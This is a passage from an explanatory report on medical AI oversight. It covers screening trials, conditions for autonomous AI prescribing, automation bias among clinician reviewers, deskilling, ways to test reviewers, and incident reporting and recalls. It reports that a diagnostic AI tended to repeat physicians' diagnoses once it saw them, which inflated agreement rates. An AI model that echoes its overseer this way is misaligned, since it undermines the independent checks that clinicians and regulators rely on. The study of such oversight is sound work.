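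A much larger trial, called EDITH, began at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It is planned to include 700,000 women and will test whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

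Even a good result from EDITH would support one human reader rather than none. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists entirely. The Spanish study provides some initial evidence, but it is a single study from one country.

### What prescribers want before an AI acts alone

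Prescribing decisions are harder to divide into safe and doubtful cases because there is often no image to classify and no single right answer. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three minimum requirements for an AI that prescribes autonomously.

The AI's confidence must be calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. It must also stop and call a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold.

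The AI must also tell the clinician why it is unsure. If several drugs are equally reasonable (aleatoric uncertainty), it should list them. If its training data included too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), it should show only the patient's data, because a clinician might trust a recommendation that has no sound basis.

Finally, it must record the reasoning and confidence behind each decision, so that others can audit it and work out who was responsible for a mistake. LaRocco and colleagues call this inferential transparency. Regulators usually receive a report of the AI's average accuracy, which would not meet this requirement.

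They tested these ideas in a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Few wanted an AI to prescribe without a clinician's approval, even for simple tasks:

| Task | Support, patients without complex conditions | Support, patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refilling low-risk drugs | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refilling high-risk drugs | 5% or less | 5% or less |
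| Starting any drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without calibrated escalation. On a five-point safety scale, where 3 meant as safe as an AI that never escalates, respondents gave a calibrated system 3.71 on average and an uncalibrated one 2.06. They apparently thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none, perhaps because people would trust it. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the threshold for escalation.

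Clinicians' views on how the AI should present uncertainty were less clear. When several drugs were reasonable, 71% wanted to see the options and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. When the AI had little data on similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted only the patient's data, so the proposal to withhold a recommendation in these cases lacks majority support. Clinicians also placed more responsibility for harm on organisations than on individuals.

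The survey is useful evidence of what clinicians would accept, but it can't show that the three requirements make patients safer. Most respondents came from one university hospital system. The question about escalation also had no option for people who oppose AI prescribing under any conditions, and some of them probably chose "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it". The 67% therefore doesn't measure willingness to allow AI prescribing once the mechanism exists.

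LaRocco and colleagues argue that their requirements remove much of what "autonomy" normally means. An AI that stops when unsure, hands over difficult cases and explains each decision is more like closely supervised decision support than an independent prescriber. They see this as the purpose of the requirements, since it limits how much authority an AI can ethically have.

Whether they are right depends on coverage, and they set no figure for it. An AI like the one in Storey's trial would leave four fifths of cases to clinicians, and few people would call it independent. If a renewal tool met all three requirements and still released 90% of requests, it would do so without a clinician approving those prescriptions first, which is substantial autonomy however well the tool documents its decisions.

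Critics could also object that medicine doesn't normally demand so much. Doctors use drugs that trials show to work even when nobody fully understands how, and regulators of self-driving cars rely on restricted use and incident records rather than an explanation of every turn. LaRocco and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the signals don't have to be perfect, but someone must be able to tell when the system should act and examine what it did. This reply is convincing for escalation and record-keeping but weaker for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They accept that this separation may be unstable when a patient's case involves both.

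### When the tool is confident and wrong

A confidence threshold stops an error only if the tool's confidence is low when it makes one. Jia and colleagues note that AI models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a threshold helps, but that they can be overconfident on cases unlike those they were trained on. They also mention a prostate cancer tool that had difficulty with certain forms of the disease, such as foamy gland carcinoma. If such a tool classified one of these samples as normal with high confidence, a threshold would not stop the mistake.

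A hospital can check calibration by grouping past decisions by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. It needs to use its own patients and equipment, and repeat the check. In Scotland, the AI flagged 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the software in the X-ray machines had changed. The AI's maker had recommended recalibrating it first, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers in London moved to a less sensitive threshold after the AI had gone live.

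A tool can be well calibrated on average and still be dangerous for one group of patients. Suppose it releases 1,000 cases with 97% confidence and gets 30 wrong, as that confidence level predicts. If 15 of those errors are among 40 transplant patients, its error rate is 38% for them and under 2% for everyone else.

Exclusion rules send such groups to a clinician however confident the tool is. The transplant rule for bowel samples and Utah's hard stops are two examples. The Scottish AI did not read 10.4% of the mammograms it received because they fell outside its intended use. A maker should count these cases when it reports coverage, since clinicians still have to handle them. Exclusion rules work only for dangers that somebody foresaw, and only if the tool has the relevant fact, so a transplant that is missing from the record won't trigger the rule.

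Vasilev and colleagues suggest having a second AI read every film independently, with a radiologist reviewing any film in which either program finds something abnormal. They estimate that this would reduce the cost saving only slightly, from 43.7% to 40.4%. They also expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. That is too optimistic, because two programs trained on similar films may miss the same rare disease.

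Nash and colleagues recommend that radiologists read a random selection of the films the AI has released, to catch dangers that nobody foresaw. The selection has to be random because confident errors look like any other released case, so checking only cases near the threshold would miss them. It also has to be large. If radiologists had read 5% of the 12,422 films in Storey's trial, or 621, they would have had a 20% chance of seeing none of the 31 misses. Reading 10% would have cut that chance to 4%. Reading a film again can't reveal a cancer that was too faint for anyone to see, so screening programmes also need to link released cases to later diagnoses. In the UK, a full count of interval cancers takes three years because women attend breast screening every three years.

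## Does human review make medical AI safer, and should it be required regardless?

Sending a doubtful case to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician decides it better than the tool would have. Every staged scheme treats pre-release review as the safest setting, which assumes that the clinician will decide better. Experiments mostly support this assumption for tools that err often, but reviewers let many errors through and overturn some correct decisions.

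### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In one crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from 200 knee MRI scans whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which steadies the knee, had ruptured. They each read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 AI-assisted readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias. Yet none of the 20 clinicians they interviewed believed that the AI had misled them.

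The 45.5% is probably too high. In about 64 other readings, clinicians who had misread a scan without the AI read it correctly with the AI, even though its suggestion was wrong. A wrong suggestion is unlikely to have helped, so clinicians must sometimes change their minds about a hard scan between readings. Some of the 132 reversals probably happened for the same reason.

The same data can also show how well the clinicians corrected the AI. For every 1,000 AI-assisted readings, the results were:

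| AI's diagnosis | Readings | Clinician's final answer right | Clinician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 909 | 903 | 6 |
| Wrong | 91 | 61 | 30 |

In an experiment on automation bias, the AI would have made 91 errors alone but made 36 with a clinician. The experiment is therefore also good evidence for human review.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its correct decisions that end up wrong after review. Review reduces the number of errors when

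e × c > (1 − e) × s

In the knee experiment, c was 67% and s was about 0.7%, so the two sides are equal when e is about 1%. If a better AI misread fewer than one scan in 100 and clinicians treated its answers the same way, their review would add more errors than it removed. A tool that has passed a gate of 99% agreement may be close to that point.

The inequality counts all errors as equally bad. If the errors that reviewers correct do ten times as much harm as those they introduce, review remains worthwhile until the tool's error rate falls to about 0.1%. That ratio is plausible for prescription renewals, because a reviewer's typical mistake would lead to an unnecessary phone call or a short delay. It is less plausible where a reviewer's mistake could lead to a needless biopsy or operation.

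### Reviewers given faulty advice

When researchers plant wrong advice, clinicians often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

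A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long, so a hospital shouldn't expect its own reviewers to do exactly this badly. But experience only partly protected reviewers from the AI's errors. In the knee experiment, too, the AI misled experts, though less often than clinicians from other specialties.

Faulty text is also easy to approve. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of physicians considered the drafts safe. If reviewers of prescription renewals also caught only a third of harmful errors and found none in 250 cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful errors would be 3.6% rather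 than 1.2%.

Showing clinicians an AI's reasoning has done little to protect them from its errors. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the AI also showed explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer to software more when its answers are harder to check.

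A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic-light signal and a score for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

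The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it could show green for a mistake that all three would make. The trial also had no group without AI. The warnings helped physicians who received faulty advice, but those physicians may still have done worse than physicians with no advice.

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers simulated this for the 16 of 200 scans on which the AI's output fell in an uncertain middle range. Misled readings fell from 132 to 77, while readings in which the AI corrected a clinician fell only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell by less, from 290 to 265. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explored a similar method for predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients. In a staged scheme, the clinician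 would decide cases where the AI is likely to mislead without seeing its answer, one of the three paths Jia and colleagues proposed.

### AI alone and AI with a clinician

To find out whether human review adds anything, researchers have to compare AI reviewed by a clinician with AI alone. Many studies report only whether clinicians do better with AI than without it, which doesn't show whether review improves on the AI.

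In an early trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of the physicians use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

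One explanation was that physicians didn't know how to use the model. In 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's assessment before making their own, and others saw it afterwards.

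| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 87% | 96% | 91% |
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second | 87% |

The better design helped physicians, but there is no sign that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone, because the difference was small enough to be chance. When physicians answered first, seeing the AI's view raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

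The knee clinicians did improve on their AI, likely partly because they could read the patient's history, while the AI analysed only the scan. In the written cases, the physicians and the AI had the same text, so the physicians could add only their own judgement.

Other evidence fits this explanation. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient knows what the note should contain, though the review warns that omissions may be harder to spot than wrong statements. Physicians who check a stranger's prescription renewal have no memory of a visit to compare it with. If they read only the AI's conversation with the patient, they are in much the same position as the physicians with written cases.

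Expertise can also be enough to make human review effective. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of responses from Google's AMIE. The cardiologists usually caught these statements, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The researchers thought it was too early to let such a model act alone.

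Everett and colleagues also found a problem with relying on agreement. The AI was supposed to assess each case independently, but it tended to repeat the physician's answers when it already had them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time if the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time if the AI had. A tool that can read a clinician's notes before it decides may therefore reach a high agreement rate by repeating them. Agreement is a useful gate only if the tool records its decision before it sees the notes.

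### Do clinicians lose the skill to review?

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work as well as check it. If routine use of AI erodes that ability, review becomes weaker while the AI accumulates the safety record that justifies relaxing review.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

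Before AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, and one result suggests there were some. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or, as senior author Yuichi Mori suggests, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their unassisted groups had already lost some skill. The average number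 of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Mori also took part in a later Norwegian study that found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first and last periods.

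The Norwegian design is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and removed the AI completely. Its results are still consistent with a modest loss among experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. After both studies, skill loss remains possible but unproven. Neither study followed doctors who had relied on AI for many years or doctors who approve prescriptions.

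Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the AI is always available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. But a staged scheme can't count on the tool always being available, because clinicians must take the work back when it fails. The clinic network could guard against skill loss by having its doctors decide a random share of renewals without AI. These decisions would also provide an independent comparison, which ordinary agreement rates do not.

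### Four conditions for useful review

*Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician knows about the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice.

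Understanding the blood pressure tool includes knowing that it tends to interpret "a water pill" as the safer drug. A doctor who knows this will check the patient's other prescriptions, but one who has heard only that the tool is 98% accurate may not.

Of the conditions for effective review, enough time is the easiest to lose. In the knee experiment, clinicians from outside sports medicine took 16.1 seconds per scan alone and 8.9 seconds with the AI. Experts took between eight and nine seconds either way. The clinicians who sped up most were also the ones the AI misled most often, though their accuracy also rose a great deal. Managers who see review times halve may assign twice as many files, leaving reviewers without the time they need for the rare bad case.

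A doctor who is allowed to overrule an AI may still find it safer for herself to follow it, even when overruling it would be better for the patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who believes that a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI was right.

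Whether a reviewer can intervene depends on practical details as well as timing. If they find a mistake, they can't warn the patient unless the clinic has a current phone number.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They distinguish three increasingly difficult things a human overseer might achieve: taking over when the system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it to perform better than either would alone. Escalation requires the overseer to be able to take over, while pre-release review requires at least the ability to detect errors. A clinician who is good at taking over difficult cases may still be poor at noticing a plausible mistake in an easy one.

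Even a good reviewer can't detect every problem by reading one file at a time. *Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) calls human review in its usual form "symbolic reassurance", partly because a lone reviewer misses some harms to particular groups. If a tool wrongly refused renewals for 4% of patients who write in Spanish and 1% of those who write in English, each refusal might look defensible, and only someone comparing the totals for the two groups would find the difference.

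### Testing the reviewers

Regulators test tools before relying on them, and they could test reviewers too. Each of the four conditions suggests a check:

| Condition | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Plant errors of the kind the tool tends to make | Reviewers catch crude errors but miss the tool's typical ones |
| Time | Record how long each file is open before approval | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the file |
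| Authority | Compare override rates and ask reviewers what followed an override | Reviewers override less after complaints about delay |
| Ability to intervene | Try to stop a test prescription after release | The pharmacy has it ready before the cancellation arrives |

Planted errors give the most information about how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose the network must show that its reviewers catch more than 80% of harmful errors, and the pass mark is 45 out of 50 planted errors. A team that catches only 80% of errors would have about a 5% chance of passing. The planted files should belong to invented patients, and the system must block them from reaching a pharmacy. Reviewers should know that some files are planted, but not which ones.

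The planted files also have to be rare, because reviewers will be more alert than usual if one file in five contains an error. At a rate of one in 100, the network would need 5,000 files, or 25 days of requests, to include 50 planted ones.

The test should include files that experts agree are correct, so that the regulator can measure both c and s from the inequality above. If reviewers catch 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject five of 250 correct renewals, then c is 90%, s is 2%, and review reduces the number of errors only if the tool's own error rate is above about 2.2%. Below that rate, the regulator has to decide whether the errors that reviewers catch are dangerous enough to justify the ones they add.

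A reviewer who never overrides the tool may not be paying attention, or the tool may be excellent. A high override rate may mean that the tool is bad or that the reviewer is too fussy. Reviewers can be compared fairly if the network assigns files to them at random. If one doctor then overrides 1 renewal in 500 while her colleagues override 15 in 500, somebody should check a sample of her approvals.

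A short review time is similarly ambiguous, because experienced doctors read quickly. If a minimum were required, people would mostly learn to leave files open while they do something else. Very short times are better used to choose which approvals a second doctor should check.

None of these tests replaces a direct comparison. For low-risk drugs, a network could randomise prescription renewals between the AI alone and the AI with a human reviewer, then count wrong renewals, delays and injuries in both groups. This would measure what the reviewer contributes, which a trial of AI against ordinary care can't do.

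### Are patients owed a human decision?

Some people would require a human decision even if that trial found that review made no difference. They think patients are entitled to have a person take responsibility for the decision, however low the error rate.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* bases this claim on answerability. When an AI-assisted decision has serious consequences, patients should be able to find out who answers for it, ask a person to reconsider it, understand the reasons and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. A program can produce reasons, but it can't lose its licence or owe anyone an apology. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that patients should be able to decline AI where law and medicine allow, and that a right to refuse is of little use without a reasonable alternative.

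This is also the best argument that professional bodies such as the American College of Physicians have. A doctor belongs to a profession that can demand an explanation and punish misconduct, and can depart from a guideline when a patient cares more about staying alert than about slightly lower blood pressure. The Utah board's demand for a new assessment at every refill rests partly on similar grounds, but also on safety claims that evidence could test.

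However, the person answerable for a tool's decisions doesn't have to approve each one in advance. A named physician could be responsible for how the tool works, reconsider any renewal on request and explain it to the patient. EU data protection law seems closer to this. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention in a fully automated decision about their health, probably at the final stage, where someone can confirm or change it. The EU's oversight duty for AI likewise requires that someone be able to step in, while the Illinois ban on AI therapy requires a professional to approve AI-generated treatment plans.

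A hurried approval gives patients little of what the principle promises. A doctor who spends 20 seconds on a stranger's file may technically have made the decision, but she can't say much about why it was right for that patient. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues against allocating responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an automated process. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further and say that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that a signature can do harm by making people trust a system more than they should.

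The principle is strongest for decisions that depend on what the patient values, such as whether to accept more side effects for a chance of a longer life. Renewing an allergy tablet at the same dose depends little on the patient's values.

### What patients have said

Supporters and critics of mandatory review both appeal to what patients want, but little evidence supports either side. *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 interview study of public views, found that people considered human oversight important but thought its level should depend on the use and the risk. One participant wanted a human always involved in critical fields such as healthcare. Another said, "I think some single decisions can be made without human oversight". Several wanted to be able to opt out at any time.

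A small study of this kind can show people's reasons, but not how many people hold each view. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* that there is too little evidence about what patients with different conditions and backgrounds want from AI in their care. They add that moral views of AI differ between countries, so a finding from Singapore may not hold in the United States. They also warn that panels drawn from patient groups tend to over-represent people who are comfortable with technology and already have access to care; rural patients with no doctor are among the least likely to be asked.

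### The cost of unnecessary review

Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, argues for removing clinicians where data show that they aren't needed. His central point in *Healthcare AI Regulation* (2024) is that patients are harmed when good tools arrive late as well as when faulty tools arrive early. An injury from a wrongly renewed prescription can be identified, but nobody investigates a stroke in a person who ran out of tablets and couldn't get an appointment. Coleman also advises healthcare companies, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

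As a tool improves, review takes more time for each harmful error it prevents. The invented network spends ten hours a day on review, enough for 30 appointments of 20 minutes. If the tool makes a harmful error in 0.5% of its 200 daily renewals and reviewers catch two thirds of those errors, the network gives up 45 appointments for each error prevented. If the error rate falls to 0.05%, it gives up 450. Review may be worthwhile at 45 appointments per error, but at 450 the doctors would probably prevent more harm by seeing patients, particularly in a county with too few doctors.

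Review can also take up the time the AI was supposed to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. AI drafts often missed clinical context, and correcting them could add to physicians' work.

One can reject case-by-case review without wanting less oversight. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current rules rely too heavily on individual clinicians to use each AI recommendation safely. The experiments support him on this point. A regulator that approves a weak tool because a doctor will check its output is relying on a safeguard that missed two-thirds of the errors in the study of message drafts.

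Supporters of required review reply that the time doctors save by reviewing less doesn't always go to patients. A clinic may cut staff instead, leaving poorer patients with a machine while richer ones still see a doctor. This fear is reasonable. A regulator could allow lighter supervision only if the clinic continues to offer as many appointments with doctors, which would address the fear more directly than making doctors read files.

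### Which disagreements data could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has yet measured:

| Claim | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Review prevents more harm than it causes | A randomised comparison of the tool alone and the tool with a reviewer |
| Review leaves other patients without care | Waiting times, days without medicine and how clinics use the hours they save |
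| Patients want a human decision | A real choice between the tool and a clinician, with the waiting time for each |
| Clinicians lose skill | Regular unaided cases over several years |
| A patient is wronged by a correct decision that no person made | None |

The answers would differ between tasks and change as tools improve, so a regulator would have to repeat the measurements. For now, the evidence favours requiring review for new tools and where reviewers can recognise errors from information the tool lacks. The evidence gives much less support to a permanent review requirement for routine decisions by a tool with a strong independent record.

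Data can't settle the last claim in the table, but they can show how much harm review prevents and how much delay it causes. If review prevented no harm and delayed 100 renewals a week, someone who still wanted to require it would have to explain why those patients should wait. Offering a human decision to anyone who asks avoids most of that difficulty, because patients who value one can choose to accept the delay. But they have a real choice only if a clinician is available in time, and a man with three tablets left can't wait six weeks for a doctor.

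## What should be reported and audited, and when should closer supervision return?

Once clinicians check only a sample of cases, the regulator learns about a tool's mistakes mainly from the company's reports and independent audits. It must also decide in advance which findings will require clinicians to supervise the tool more closely again.

### What a regulator needs to see

Suppose the invented clinic network's tool has reached the sampled-audit stage. Its report for one month might contain these figures:

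| Figure | One month | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 6,000 | A jump may bring in new kinds of patient |
| Tool renewed | 4,800 | A rise may mean the tool has become less cautious |
| Tool refused | 300 | A rise may leave more people without medicine |
| Tool escalated to a clinician | 900 | A fall may mean the tool is missing doubtful cases |
| Clinician or pharmacist overrode a renewal | 24 | A rise may mean more errors, or more attentive pharmacists |
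| Near misses | 6 | A cluster may have a single cause |
| Known injuries | 1 | Usually too few to show a trend |

A near miss is a dangerous error caught before it hurts the patient, as when a pharmacist notices that someone taking lisinopril has also been prescribed spironolactone. Near misses often have the same causes as injuries but happen more often, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. The regulator also needs the total number of renewals to tell whether a rise in near misses means that the tool is making errors at a higher rate or only that it is handling more renewals. Six near misses in 4,800 renewals, for example, is a rate of one in 800.

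The network should also split each figure by software version and patient group. If the tool refused 80 of 1,000 requests from patients over 75 and 220 of 5,000 from younger ones, the refusal rates would be 8% and 4.4%. Older patients have more kidney disease, so the tool may be right to refuse a larger share of their requests. An auditor would have to read some of the refusals to find out.

### Legal duties to report harm

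The law requires much less than this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the legal duties in the United States, and *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares deadlines across countries.

| Law | What the maker must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
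| EU device law | Serious incidents | 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 15 for the rest |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | Normally 15 days |

Suppose the man who takes both drugs goes to hospital with dangerously high potassium. If the tool is legally a device, its American maker must report the injury on learning of it. If the pharmacist catches the error first, the maker may decide it has nothing to report, because the software ran as designed.

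EU device law covers more because its definition of an incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), includes a deterioration in a device's performance as well as a malfunction. Makers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, so a gradual decline could be reportable before it seriously harmed anyone.

The AI Act's general definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, but for medical devices the Act requires reports only on violations of fundamental rights, to avoid duplicating device law (Taylor Wessing, 2025). An example might be a tool that refused renewals more often to one ethnic group for no medical reason. A clinic that discovers a serious incident must tell the maker immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the clinic can't reach the maker, it takes on the maker's duties, according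 to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. These duties will probably have little effect on medical devices before August 2028.

### Why few reports don't prove safety

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of incident reports for AI devices and found 943 reports, linked to 823 devices, from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two thirds of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. None of the reports included the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible.

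Later counts are similar. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 stand-alone AI products with no incident report or recall in FDA's databases, including programs that detect cancer and fractures.

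Hardian Health also counted one report for all autonomous programs for diabetic eye disease. In its trial, IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with the disease, so these programs have almost certainly missed many people since 2018. But a miss at the expected rate isn't a malfunction in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is clearly wrong about the group, but no single patient's result proves it, and the law calls for reports on individual patients.

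Doctors also fail to report harm that they notice. In the survey *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67% of physicians thought they would probably tell the FDA about harm from a drug or device, but only 49% expected the same of the average colleague. The most common reasons for not reporting were not knowing how, not having time and not knowing that they should.

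A safety organisation heard about more problems by asking directly. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes its survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

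### What recalls add

In a recall, a maker corrects or withdraws a faulty product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. If tools that move to lighter supervision follow the same pattern, auditors should check them most heavily in the first year.

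Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. The link between lacking a published study and being recalled was much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices, but Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing.

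Ren and colleagues also compared the recalls with incident reports in the United States and safety notices in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. A regulator who relied on public reports would apparently have had no warning about half of the devices, although matching by name may have missed some reports. The two sources were more useful together than alone, since makers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both.

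Recalls are also an incomplete measure. Lee and colleagues couldn't count software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so the figures may miss dangerous errors that they corrected quietly.

### A petition to replace review with monitoring

The gaps in these data mattered in 2026, when FDA had to decide whether monitoring after sale could replace some of its premarket review. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, had submitted a petition in October 2025 covering software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises findings on scans. The petition would have let a company with one cleared product of a relevant type sell further ones without a new 510(k) application, provided it monitored them and trained users.

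The petition would have reduced FDA's role rather than the radiologist's, because the company could sell only to sites whose users were able to interpret scans without the AI. The American College of Radiology (2026) told FDA that its members were nevertheless worried. Success with one product doesn't show that a company can build another for a different part of the body. Radiologists also aren't paid specifically to monitor AI, and small practices may be unable to check it themselves. If FDA granted the petition, the college wanted makers to join an independent national registry that would compare each site's results with national benchmarks and report them by patient group.

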